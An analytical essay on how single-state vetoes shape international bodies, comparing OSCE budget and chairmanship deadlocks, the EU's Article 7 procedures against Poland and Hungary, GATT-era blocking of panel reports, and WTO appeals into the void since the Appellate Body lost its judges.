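The damage a single objection can do depends on what happens when states fail to agree. A field mission's mandate expires unless the states renew it, so one objection closes the mission. Russia ended the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine this way in March 2022 and the OSCE's remaining office there in June. The chairmanship also stays vacant until every state agrees on a candidate. Before the invasion, Russia had already blocked Estonia's bid to chair the OSCE in 2024.

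The budget has a softer default, because without agreement the OSCE still receives monthly instalments of one-twelfth of the previous year's budget, which cover existing work but not new projects. The states agreed no annual budget between 2021 and March 2026. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) explains that the instalments stayed at the 2021 level while inflation reduced what they could buy. A state that wants a smaller organisation may be content with this. Sputnik's *Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE’s Budget* (2026), a report by Russian state media, carried a November 2026 interview in which Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyansky, said that the OSCE would "not be left completely without money in any case".

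The United States also used this leverage. In December 2025 it demanded cuts of at least €15 million from a budget of about €140 million, according to Swissinfo's *La OSCE supera un bloqueo de cuatro años al aprobar un presupuesto* (2026). The budget that the states finally adopted on 19 March 2026 was €123.1 million. This was about €15 million, or 10.9%, below the 2021 level, a cut close to the American minimum. More than 100 of roughly 2,000 staff lost their jobs as a result. Russia owed the organisation nearly €22 million at the end of 2025, as LB.ua's *В ОБСЄ вперше за пять років погодили річний бюджет* (2026) reports.

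On 27 November 2026 the states agreed a budget of €123.2 million for 2027. Polyansky said that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters took its comments into account, and that spending on the OSCE's human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level. The Russian state agency TASS reported his account in *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), and he had an interest in presenting the result as a success. If his account is right, Russia used its consent to the whole budget to hold down spending on the bodies most likely to criticise it.

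The chair was still undecided when the ministers met in Lugano on 3 December, four weeks before the Swiss term was due to end. Switzerland had proposed a package of six future chairs, but Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026) records that the states had not agreed on it. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, warned that the OSCE would be paralysed without a chair. According to TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026), Polyansky said that Turkey was blocking Cyprus, its long-standing adversary, so Russia was not the obvious obstacle.

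Not all of this was retaliation for accusations. States had argued over the OSCE's budget for years before the invasion, and Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, attributes the later deadlock partly to general antagonism between Russia and the West. But a state found in breach could use the same vetoes. Drafters who remove the veto over findings therefore also need budgets that continue by default, and preferably a chair that rotates automatically.

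### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

The European Union is far more integrated than the OSCE and passes most of its laws by majority vote. Yet its procedure for finding that a member has abandoned the Union's basic values has the same weakness as paragraph 16. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union sets out three steps. The accused state has no vote at any of them, so with 27 members, the thresholds apply to the other 26.

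| Step | Who decides | Majority needed | Can one ally block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a "clear risk of a serious breach" | The Council, made up of ministers | Four-fifths, or 21 of 26 states | No, it takes six states |
| Finding of a "serious and persistent breach" | The European Council, made up of heads of state or government | Unanimity, though abstentions do not block | Yes |
| Suspension of rights, including voting rights | The Council | 72% of the states, or 19 of 26, with 65% of their population | No |

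The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states can propose a warning. Only the Commission or a third of the states can propose a finding of breach, and the Parliament must consent to both. The finding requires unanimity, but the suspension of voting rights that can follow requires only a qualified majority, although press reports often mistakenly say that the suspension needs unanimity.

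The EU has opened the procedure twice. The Commission proposed a warning to Poland in December 2017, mainly over the independence of its courts. The Parliament did the same for Hungary in September 2018 over concerns about judges, corruption, media freedom and minority rights under Viktor Orbán. Orbán had said in January 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland, and Poland's foreign ministry gave Hungary a similar assurance after the Parliament's vote.

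These promises created the same problem as with Russia and Belarus, since Poland and Hungary could each veto a finding against the other. Taking away Hungary's vote first would not have helped, because that required a finding against Hungary, which Poland could veto.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton, therefore proposed in 2016 that the EU proceed against both states at once, so that neither could vote on the other. This fits the purpose of the exclusion, since two governments that have agreed to shield each other are hardly neutral judges. The argument was also stronger than the similar one about Belarus, because each government faced accusations about its own courts and not just about helping the other. But the EU treaties exclude only the representative of "the Member State in question", and there would have been a separate vote on each state. A state also keeps its voting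 rights until the Council suspends them at the third step, so Hungary could have argued that an accusation alone did not take away its vote on Poland. The EU never tested the proposal.

Even if it had worked, other allies might have appeared. Hungary could no longer count on Poland after a new Polish government took office in December 2023, but in January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to punish Hungary.

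One ally could not have blocked a warning, which needed only four-fifths of the states, but the Council did not issue one in either case. Ministers may have been reluctant to judge a colleague whose vote they needed on other matters. They may also have seen little point in a warning when everyone knew that an ally would block the next step. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Parliament blamed the worsening situation partly on the lack of progress in the Council, condemned Hungary's use of its veto as leverage, and called for action on a finding, according to Reporter.gr's *Κρίση του κράτους δικαίου στην Ουγγαρία*.

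The EU had more success withholding money. In 2022 the Council used a separate law to withhold funds from Hungary by qualified majority, so a single ally could not block the decision. That law applies only when a breach of the EU's values threatens the EU's budget or finances. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian opponent of Orbán in the European Parliament, credits the loss of EU funds in 2022 with his later defeat. Her claim, which tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports, is hard to test because voters had other reasons to turn against a government that had been in power for sixteen years.

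The Polish case ended in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition replaced the government the Commission had accused and moved to meet the Commission's demands on the courts. LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) notes that neither procedure had reached the sanctions stage. Hungary also changed course through an election, in which Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026. By November, his government had changed more than a hundred laws to restore judicial independence and fight corruption, and the EU released billions of euros in response.

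The Hungarian procedure was nevertheless still at its first step in late November 2026. In June Magyar had announced that he and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, agreed that it should end by the autumn. Gândul's *Peter Magyar anunță un acord cu Metsola pentru închiderea procedurii Articolului 7* reports that Metsola's office was more cautious and said any decision would depend on further reforms. The Parliament expected to vote in December. Ending the procedure requires a two-thirds majority, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part.

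Magyar's allies in the centre-right European People's Party have 184 seats. They maintain in the EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values. Three groups further to the right, which always opposed the procedure, have almost 200 seats. Together they would still be about 100 votes short of ending it, and in a debate on 24 November the Social Democrats, liberals and Greens suggested that it was too early to do so. Magyar's government could therefore remain under a procedure that the Parliament opened against Orbán, although the Council has never voted on whether Orbán's government posed a risk.

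## How the WTO came to adopt rulings unless every member objects

An ally cannot protect an accused state in the WTO, because a ruling there stands unless every member objects to it. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), was a 1947 treaty that governed international trade for almost half a century. Its members handled disputes by consensus, so the accused state could veto every step, as Hudec (1999) explains in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*. The accused state could refuse to let a panel hear the case, block the panel's report, and block any trade sanctions the complainant wanted to impose for non-compliance.

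According to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), GATT's text provided for votes and did not mention consensus. The members had created the accused state's veto through practice.

### Blocked reports and blocked penalties

In the 1980s Canada put a duty on beef from the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, to offset subsidies. A GATT panel found in 1987 that the duty broke the rules, but the members never adopted its report, according to *Reports*, the WTO's official list of GATT panel reports. In *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993) count this among seven cases before 1990 in which the complainant won a ruling but the ruling failed.

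The Community used the same veto in a dispute over its payments to oilseed growers and processors. A first panel had found that the payments undermined the "reasonable expectations" of the United States, and in 1992 a second panel found that the harm was continuing. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) recounts that the Community blocked the second report and tried to renegotiate its tariff commitments instead. The United States then announced 200% tariffs on European white wine, rapeseed oil and wheat gluten, and the two sides signed a settlement in December 1993. According to the WTO, they never agreed on whether the report had been adopted.

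Even after a report was adopted, the losing state could block a penalty. In 1987 a panel ruled against American taxes on petroleum and certain imported substances, and the members adopted its report. The United States had still not complied in 1988, so the European Community and Canada asked for permission to retaliate. The United States replied that new legislation was imminent, and blocked even a Canadian proposal for a small group to examine the request.

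GATT's members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, after the United States had kept its restrictions on dairy imports despite a ruling. They allowed the Netherlands to limit its imports of American wheat flour to 60,000 tons in 1953, but the Netherlands never did so. The United States abstained and said it was satisfied with the report, so the one authorised penalty had the consent of the state it targeted.

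### How often governments blocked reports

The WTO's database of GATT disputes lists 136 reports between 1948 and 1995. The members adopted 96, or 71%. They considered another 28 without adopting them and never considered nine. (The categories add up to 137, so the database probably counts one report twice.) The 28, about one report in five, are the best available measure of blocking.

This measure leaves out cases that never reached a report. Of the 207 complaints that Hudec and colleagues traced up to 1989, governments withdrew or abandoned 55 without a ruling or a settlement. Many did so for innocent reasons, but the researchers concluded that in nine cases the complaint was valid and the complainant gave up because it did not expect GATT's procedure to respond effectively.

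Blocking became much more common at the end of the GATT period. Hudec counts 12 of GATT's last 29 panel rulings that the members did not adopt, including six of the last nine. In October 1993, the trade and development news bulletin SUNS (1993) reported that the members had adopted only one of the panel reports circulated in 14 current cases.

Hudec's explanation is that governments had already agreed by the end of 1990 to replace GATT's procedure with one that had no veto. Until then, a government that blocked a report damaged a system it might need later as a complainant. Once that system was about to end, a government could block reports with little harm to itself. The negotiations may also have encouraged delay more directly. According to SUNS, several governments that had accepted rulings were making compliance depend on the outcome of the talks.

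### Why most losing states accepted rulings anyway

Before those last years, losing states had usually complied. Hudec and colleagues know the outcome of 67 rulings of violation up to 1989, and 60 (90%) brought the complainant some benefit. In 37 cases the accused state removed the offending measure in direct response to the ruling. In eight more the measure disappeared for largely unrelated reasons, and in 15 the state took some significant action without removing the measure completely.

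Hudec attributes this record to what governments wanted from GATT. They strongly believed that every member had a right to an impartial hearing, and an accused state felt pressure to comply once other members thought a ruling was correct, even if it had blocked the ruling's adoption. Large countries also had reasons to prefer rules to constant bargaining, because rules made conditions more predictable for business and helped governments resist their own industries' demands for protection.

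A ruling could also help the government that lost. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* suggests that a minister wanting to remove a trade barrier might prefer to fight the case and lose, because the government could then blame GATT for an unpopular decision. Such decisions could be very unpopular. In June 1989 Norway's delegate told other members that more than 200,000 people had signed a petition against adopting one report, which affected a rural area with few other jobs.

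The 90% figure probably makes the consensus rule look better than it was, because it covers only disputes that reached a ruling, and a complainant who expected a veto had less reason to spend months on a case. Accused states could also see the benefits of compliance unusually clearly, since a government defending its beef duties one year might be challenging another's the next, whereas Belgrade had no prospect of a similar change of roles in the CSCE. Hudec concludes that political will matters more than binding procedure. That seems right for most GATT disputes, but the last few years suggest that this will can disappear quickly when governments no longer expect to need the system.

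### From a threat of sanctions to the bargain of 1994

GATT's members discussed the veto during the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that ran from 1986 to 1994. In a 1988 remark quoted in *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025), the European Community admitted that it might seem "illogical" for a party to veto a report, because that made the party "both judge and jury in its own case". But the Community thought it "equally illogical" to prevent a state from blocking a panel's interpretation of the law, since the interpretation could create obligations the state had never accepted.

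Both points have merit, because a panel report decides who won the dispute and, in doing so, interprets the rule, which may affect later disputes between other states. The loser is a poor judge of who won, but it has as much right as any other member to a say in what the rule means.

The members at first kept their veto over reports. On 12 April 1989 they approved a set of reforms for trial use until the end of the negotiations (GATT 1989). A complainant would get a panel no later than the second Council meeting that considered its request, unless the Council decided otherwise. If the parties could not agree on panellists within 20 days, either could ask the Director-General, the head of GATT's staff, to appoint them. But the members would still adopt reports by consensus, with only the added provision that they should avoid delay.

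The first of these reforms came close to negative consensus. The Council worked by consensus, so a complainant could prevent it from "deciding otherwise" by objecting. Governments would accept this for an inquiry but not for a finding. According to Hudec, the general feeling was that disputes went better when accused states took part voluntarily, and that forcing rulings on them would be unproductive.

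They changed their minds within a year because of American trade policy. Section 301 of US trade law provides for sanctions against countries that the US government itself judges to have broken trade rules or treated American trade unreasonably. Congress greatly expanded the policy in 1988. Other members found this so threatening that they called a special session of the GATT Council to demand a change. The United States answered that GATT's procedure was too slow and weak to protect it, and particularly criticised the veto. But in May 1989, SUNS (1989) reported, the United States itself used the veto to block a panel report that Japan, Canada and many other members wanted to adopt.

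The other governments offered to accept a stricter procedure without a veto if the United States gave up sanctions based on its own judgment. The new procedure also included an appeal stage, so that a losing state could challenge a poor report it could no longer block. Negotiators agreed on the main elements by the end of 1989, governments signed the final agreements in 1994, and the WTO opened in January 1995.

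The American promise had limits. The United States kept the part of Section 301 that lets companies complain to their own government. It also suggested that the new rule against unilateral sanctions was only a pledge to concede that such sanctions were illegal, not a promise never to use them.

Hudec doubts that the deal showed any new enthusiasm for binding rulings. In his view, governments accepted a serious but more distant risk that the new procedure would demand more than they could deliver, because the alternative was an almost certain breakdown if the United States carried out its threats. Vidigal cites Andrew Stoler, the main American negotiator, who recalled that stopping the United States from acting alone was a major objective for all the other parties. Members therefore gave up their vetoes mainly because a powerful state had shown that it could punish them without their consent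 anyway.

### The five steps, and how long they take

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the new procedure. Disputes go through the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit. This body still decides by ordinary consensus unless an article provides otherwise, so the drafters had to remove the veto one procedural step at a time. They left it in place for the appointment of appeal judges, which later allowed the United States to block appointments until the Appellate Body had no members.

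| Step | Article | Deadline | What the accused state can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | 6.1 | The second meeting with the request on its agenda | Refuse once |
| Appointing panellists | 8.7 | If the parties disagree after 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint, which takes up to 10 more days | Oppose nominees, for "compelling reasons", before that |
| Adopting the panel report | 16.4 | 60 days after members receive it | Appeal |
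| Adopting the appeal report | 17.14 | 30 days after members receive it | Record its disagreement |
| Authorising retaliation | 22.6 | 30 days after the time for compliance runs out | Take the amount to arbitration |

A complainant must first ask for talks. If the talks do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel. The accused state may refuse the first request, but at the next meeting the members must set up the panel unless they decide by consensus not to.

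Russia's complaint about the EU's carbon border measure, which puts a charge on imports based on the emissions from making them, shows how the rule works. The EU refused Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026, and the case went to a panel on 25 September. Russia did not need support from any other member, and the refusal delayed the panel by only about two months. The United States used the same right on 24 November, when it refused Brazil's first request for a panel on US tariffs. If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot stop the panel.

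An accused state could still obstruct a panel by refusing to agree on who should sit on it. Article 8.7 prevents this by giving the choice to the Director-General, who must consult the two parties but does not need their agreement. Here the members delegate the decision to an official instead of using negative consensus.

The panel normally has three members. Citizens of the states in the dispute cannot serve unless both sides agree, and governments may not give panellists instructions. The panel should report within six months, or three in urgent cases, and its report should be circulated no more than nine months after the panel is created. Both sides see a draft and can ask the panel to reconsider particular points. These protections matter more under negative consensus than they did under GATT, because no single member can block the report.

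Members have at least 20 days to study the report, and any that object must send written reasons at least ten days before the meeting. The objections go on record but do not prevent adoption. Article 16.4 requires the Dispute Settlement Body to adopt the report within 60 days of circulation unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it.

An appeal suspends adoption of the panel's report until the Appellate Body has finished. Three of its seven members hear each case, consider only questions of law, and may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions. They should take 60 days and may take no more than 90. Under Article 17.14, WTO members adopt the appeal report within 30 days unless they reject it by consensus, and the parties must accept it "unconditionally".

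The losing state has 30 days after adoption to explain how it will comply. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period", which should not normally exceed 15 months. An arbitrator sets the period if the parties cannot agree. If the state has still not complied by the end of it, the two sides negotiate over compensation. If they fail to agree, the complainant may ask to withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value, for example by raising tariffs on the other state's goods. Article 22.6 requires the members to grant the request within 30 days of the end of the compliance period unless they reject it by consensus. The losing state can dispute the amount before an arbitrator, but it cannot veto retaliation as the United States did in 1988.

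These deadlines still leave the losing state a lot of time. The Understanding allows about 12 months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of its ruling when there is an appeal. With 15 months to comply and 30 days for authorisation, a state can keep an unlawful tariff for about 28 months after the panel is created before it faces lawful retaliation. It also does not have to pay for damage already done. Vidigal traces this to GATT practice in the 1950s and 1960s, when panels and officials concentrated on getting states to change their conduct rather than on compensating the victims.

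### Why the winner prevents rejection

A single member can prevent a report's rejection by objecting, and the state that won will almost always do so. A winning complainant wants the report adopted because it cannot seek retaliation without it, while a state cleared of a breach wants that finding adopted. Many reports give each side part of what it asked for, so both have a reason to oppose rejection.

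Lamp calls rejection "a virtually impossible proposition", and there is no known case in which WTO members have rejected a panel or appeal report this way. Hudec, who reviewed the first three years, writes that once the WTO began work "the vetoes stopped". Some of the same governments had blocked six of GATT's last nine reports, so it is unlikely that they had all become more willing to accept defeat.

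Governments also challenged each other's measures more often under the new procedure. Hudec counts 98 measures challenged in its first 3.3 years, about 30 a year, compared with about 16 a year between 1990 and 1993. The end of the veto was probably one reason. But the WTO agreements also created new obligations on services, intellectual property and other subjects, which gave governments more to complain about.

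The complainant can still stop a case. The parties may settle at any time, and the panel then reports only that they have found a solution. A complainant can also ask the panel to suspend its work, and the panel's authority lapses if the suspension lasts more than 12 months. Russia could benefit from recruiting Belarus as an ally in the OSCE, but a powerful state accused in the WTO gains nothing by recruiting allies. It may gain a lot by pressuring the complainant, especially a small one that depends on it for trade or security.

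### What happens when a panel gets the law wrong

Automatic adoption also removed a way to block mistaken interpretations. Some Uruguay Round negotiators raised this, arguing that consensus had a "protective function" for rules that all the members had agreed. The WTO's *GATT disputes*, a history of the old procedure, cites a 1996 Appellate Body ruling that adopted panel reports create "legitimate expectations" and should be taken into account by later panels. A panel's mistake can therefore change what members other than the losing state are thought to be obliged to do, even though none of them agreed to the change.

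GATT's members sometimes overturned panel findings. Hudec and colleagues found 63 cases up to 1989 in which the members ruled on a dispute after a panel had. The members upheld the panel in 58. In three cases, on the tax practices of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, they reversed a finding of violation, and in two others they set aside a finding of no violation. Hudec names those two, on Spanish soybean oil and on imports of car springs into the United States, among the most criticised decisions of the period.

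In these five cases the members acted together. A veto by the loser is a much less reliable way to catch errors, because the loser has a reason to use it whether or not the panel was right. In June 1989 Canada again blocked a report on Japanese timber tariffs, in a case it had brought and lost. Canada called the panel's legal arguments doubtful and damaging, and SUNS (1989) reported that Australia and New Zealand were among its supporters. Canada may well have been right about the law, but it would have had the same interest in blocking a sound report. The vetoes of GATT's last years are also easier to explain by the approaching change of rules than by a sudden run of bad panels.

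Defenders of automatic adoption can also point to the Appellate Body, which was supposed to correct legal errors without letting the losing party decide what counted as an error. This is a good safeguard against mistakes by panels, but not against mistakes by the Appellate Body itself, because members adopt its reports just as automatically. The Understanding provides that rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, but the judges themselves decide whether they have stayed within that limit.

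WTO members can overrule the judges. The agreement that established the WTO gives them alone the power to adopt an authoritative interpretation of its rules, by a three-quarters majority. Lamp points out that they had not used this power in thirty years. Under GATT, a dissatisfied state could block a report by objecting when it came up for adoption. Now it must start a separate process, propose its own reading of the rule and win the support of three-quarters of the members, or in practice all of them.

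Stoler recalled that the United States and some of its allies feared that developing countries would use decision-making in the WTO to undo the agreements just negotiated, so they purposely made the conditions for using this power too demanding to meet. The United States later had particular reason to regret this, because it strongly objected to how the Appellate Body interpreted the rules on anti-dumping duties, which countries impose on imports sold at unfairly low prices.

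Lamp therefore blames the members as well as the judges. Many of the anti-dumping disputes concerned "zeroing", a calculation method that tends to raise the duty. If the members had settled after the first case whether the rules allowed it, he argues, they could have avoided decades of litigation. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames negative consensus alone. But the negotiators had made rulings almost impossible to reject, and correcting them was almost as hard, so a state that thought the judges were wrong had few lawful ways to respond.

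A draft reform from February 2024, produced in talks led by the Guatemalan diplomat Marco Molina, would separate the outcome of a case from the interpretation of the law. Members would form a working group to discuss interpretations in rulings, which could suggest an authoritative interpretation or recommend that the Dispute Settlement Body agree that a particular reading "shall not be considered persuasive". The winner could keep its result even if the members rejected the reasoning, which would meet both of the Community's concerns from 1988. But the Dispute Settlement Body would presumably decide this by ordinary consensus, so the winner could block the decision.

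## How losing states regained a way to block WTO rulings

Since December 2019, a state that loses before a WTO panel has been able to block the ruling by making what trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. WTO members must still adopt a panel report unless they all agree to reject it, but they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has no judges, so the appeal stays pending indefinitely.

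Appellate Body judges serve limited terms, and WTO members fill vacancies by ordinary consensus, so a single objection keeps a seat empty. As Pahis explains in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024), states can still get a panel and a report because choosing panellists does not require consensus, but an appeal now joins "a long, stationary, and growing queue".

The losing state gives up nothing by waiting, because it owes nothing for past damage and the complainant cannot retaliate until the appeal is over. An appeal that nobody hears therefore protects the losing state about as well as its GATT veto did.

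### A hundred refusals to appoint judges

The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The body shrank as judges' terms ended, and in December 2019 it fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. The last judge's term expired in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

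Other members have responded by repeatedly proposing at Dispute Settlement Body meetings that the WTO start selecting judges. McLoone (2026) reported that the United States blocked the proposal for the 100th time on 25 September 2026. The proposal came up for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented it on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members. That is almost 80%, which would be enough to pass under a three-quarters majority rule. The United States is the only opponent named in the official summary, WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

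The United States' main complaint is that the judges made law. The dispute settlement process "was never intended to make new rules for WTO Members", the American delegation said in April 2026 (Office of the US Trade Representative, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). It added that the limits on judges protect American sovereignty, because without them the WTO could bind the country to rules that Congress never approved. In October it listed 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of what it considers judges exceeding those limits. It has also accused the judges of missing their 90-day deadline, giving opinions on questions they did not need to decide, and reviewing panels' findings of fact, although appeals cover only questions of law.

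The complaint about deadlines is easy to check. It is harder to settle whether the judges created new obligations, because a judge who applies a vague rule has to give it some meaning. The United States also had no practical way to get the members to overrule an interpretation. But its refusal to appoint judges has taken a working appeal away from every member, including those that had no part in the disputes, without correcting any of the 56 rulings it objects to.

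Colombia replies that the Understanding obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise, and that talks on reform are no reason to stop doing so. In February 2026 it said that the sponsors "did not and do not consent to the erosion of the dispute settlement system". The United States answers that the Appellate Body should not go on operating fully while members discuss how to reform it. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that in May the United States asked for an agenda item on reform that would go further than bringing back the Appellate Body "with all of its fundamental problems".

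Colombia has the better legal argument but little means of acting on it. The members share the duty to fill vacancies, but the consensus rule lets any one of them refuse. If another member brought a case against the United States over the refusal and won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

It is also unclear what would satisfy the United States. The paper it circulated on dispute settlement in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to *TIMELINE* (2026), Trade β Blog's chronology of the reform talks. In its April 2026 statement, it said that members first needed "to reflect on whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system". A state has little reason to hurry the talks if it can block any ruling against it while they continue.

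### The ruling on American clean energy credits

WTO dispute DS623 began with the Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The act gives clean energy projects a tax credit, and a bonus if they use enough American material. To earn the bonus, a project had to use only American steel and iron and buy a share of its manufactured components in the United States, starting at 40% and rising to 55% for most projects. China complained in March 2024 that the bonus discriminated against imports, and the panel's report came out on 30 January 2026.

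The United States did not contest that the bonus broke the rules, Naidu (2026) points out in *Into the Void*, an analysis for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. Its only defence was that the bonus fell under an exception for measures that protect public morals, because Americans object morally to unfair competition. The panel looked at what cabinet members and senators had said about the law and found arguments about energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing, but none about morality.

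The design of the bonus was also inconsistent with the defence. A project built with foreign steel still received the basic credit, which would be strange if the government thought the steel morally objectionable. The steel rule also excluded steel from every foreign country, including those that the United States regarded as sharing its moral concerns.

The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, as ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reported. Adoption of its report was on the agenda for 24 February. The United States appealed on 23 February, and the chair removed the item when the meeting opened, according to the WTO summary reposted in SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States refused for the 95th time to let members start choosing the judges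 who would hear its appeal.

Under the Understanding's general time limits, a working Appellate Body would have had to rule by about 24 May, and the members would have adopted the result by about 23 June. The judges might have reversed the panel. The United States complained that the report avoided meaningful findings on what it called China's non-market policies. The EU said the case showed the need for an appeal stage to check how panels interpret the law, but also said that appealing "amounts to effectively blocking this dispute in the current circumstances", according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), a record by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

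Without an adopted report, the United States had no WTO duty to meet the October date, and China cannot ask for permission to retaliate. The United States thus blocked a finding of breach even though it had not contested the breach and had lost on its only defence.

Naidu suggests that being able to appeal into the void also affects how governments argue their cases, because a government that can ignore a ruling has less need of a good defence. She quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought that exceptions for natural resources or for human, animal and plant life would have been more plausible defences. In his view, the Trump administration "preferred to play a predictably losing hand" rather than defend Biden's climate policy. Naidu's explanation is plausible, but the administration's dislike of the policy may have been enough reason not to defend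 it.

### How many appeals, and by whom

Published counts of appeals into the void differ. Naidu, citing the WTO's list, puts the total at more than thirty by July 2026. In September the director of the WTO's legal affairs division gave a figure of 25, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The lower figure may leave out disputes the parties later settled, or appeals already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped work. Naidu's figure is better sourced because it comes from the list rather than a newspaper's summary of a briefing.

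According to Pahis, panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022, and governments appealed 18 of them (72%) into the void.

| State that appealed | Reports appealed | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | China (three), Canada, Korea, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| India | 3 | Australia, Brazil, Guatemala |
| China | 1 | United States |
| European Union | 1 | Russia |
| Indonesia | 1 | European Union |
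| Korea | 1 | Japan |
| Morocco | 1 | Tunisia |
| Pakistan | 1 | United Arab Emirates |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Qatar |

Many other governments have used the gap that the United States created. Naidu also names the Dominican Republic, Panama, Thailand and Türkiye, and finds that developing countries account for more than half of all the appeals.

The accused state filed 17 of the 18 appeals in the table. China filed the other after losing a case it had brought against American duties on solar panels. A complainant that loses has little to gain from appealing, because it wants the panel's conclusion reversed and the Appellate Body has no members to reverse it. An accused state that loses only needs to keep the report from being adopted, and an appeal does that.

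Measured this way, blocking is more common than it was under GATT, where members failed to adopt about one report in five overall and 12 of the last 29. But the comparison exaggerates how much governments' attitudes have changed. Losing parties were already appealing about 90% of recent reports when the Appellate Body still worked, so many may simply have kept appealing as before. Every party also has a right to appeal, while objecting to a GATT report meant openly refusing to accept it.

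Still, some governments seem to appeal because nobody will hear the case. Pahis found five disputes in which the parties had agreed to take any appeal to arbitration, and the accused state appealed in only two. One of the parties appealed into the void in 18 of the 22 cases where nothing prevented it. Five disputes are too few to prove much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The risk of an appeal into the void has probably discouraged complaints as well. Governments started only 22 disputes from 2020 to 2022, about seven a year, compared with an average of 24 a year over the previous quarter-century. The number recovered somewhat to 13 in 2025. Pahis thinks that the risk of a worthless victory is "almost certainly" one of several causes of the decline. But 14 of the 22 disputes from 2020 to 2022 involved at least one state that had not accepted arbitration, so some complainants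 went ahead knowing that the other side could block the result. They may have hoped that a favourable report would still help them in negotiations.

### An appeal court for those who want one

In April 2020, 19 members, counting the EU as one, announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), a substitute for the Appellate Body. They promised to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them, and not to block rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body during that time. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each case.

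The MPIA's rules address several of the American complaints. Arbitrators may consider only questions of law, should decide only what is needed to resolve the dispute, and have 90 days to do it. The United States has not joined, which suggests that its objection to binding appeals is not only about delays and overlong rulings.

By late March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members, after Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. This total seems to count the EU's 27 states separately. A month earlier, when the MPIA had 58 members, the EU said they accounted for close to 60% of world trade. Members include China, Japan and Brazil. In October 2026 the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, urged Indonesia to join, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported.

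Arbitrators under the arrangement had decided two appeals by March 2026. The first concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. A panel found that Colombia should not have opened its investigation on the evidence it had, which used British prices to judge whether the fries were unfairly cheap. Colombia appealed on 6 October 2022, and the WTO received the arbitrators' award 76 days later. Colombia said that it had changed its procedures to comply in November 2025, but in February 2026 the EU still considered the matter unresolved.

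Okonjo-Iweala argues that the MPIA's success should be judged by its members' promise not to appeal into the void, rather than by the number of appeals. This is reasonable, because a state that knows it cannot block a report has more reason to accept it or settle. But the MPIA's effect is then hard to measure, since nobody knows how many of its members would have appealed into the void without it.

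#### Why it binds only the states that join

The MPIA rests on Article 25 of the Understanding, which lets the parties to a dispute use arbitration if both agree. Its members agreed in advance, but their agreement binds only them. Imposing arbitration on every WTO member would have required changing the Understanding, which takes consensus, so the United States could have blocked it by objecting.

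Members can also still appeal into the void against outsiders. By the end of 2022 the EU, China and Pakistan had each done so. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed a report on European steel duties, and the EU said it did not consider the panel's findings persuasive. The EU had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration. Indonesia had earlier appealed a different case, about its raw materials, into the void while such an offer was open.

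The same gap affects newer cases. Swissinfo's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* notes that Russia's dispute over the EU's carbon border measure could still be blocked, even though Russia has its panel. If Brazil wins its case on American tariffs, the United States can appeal the panel's report.

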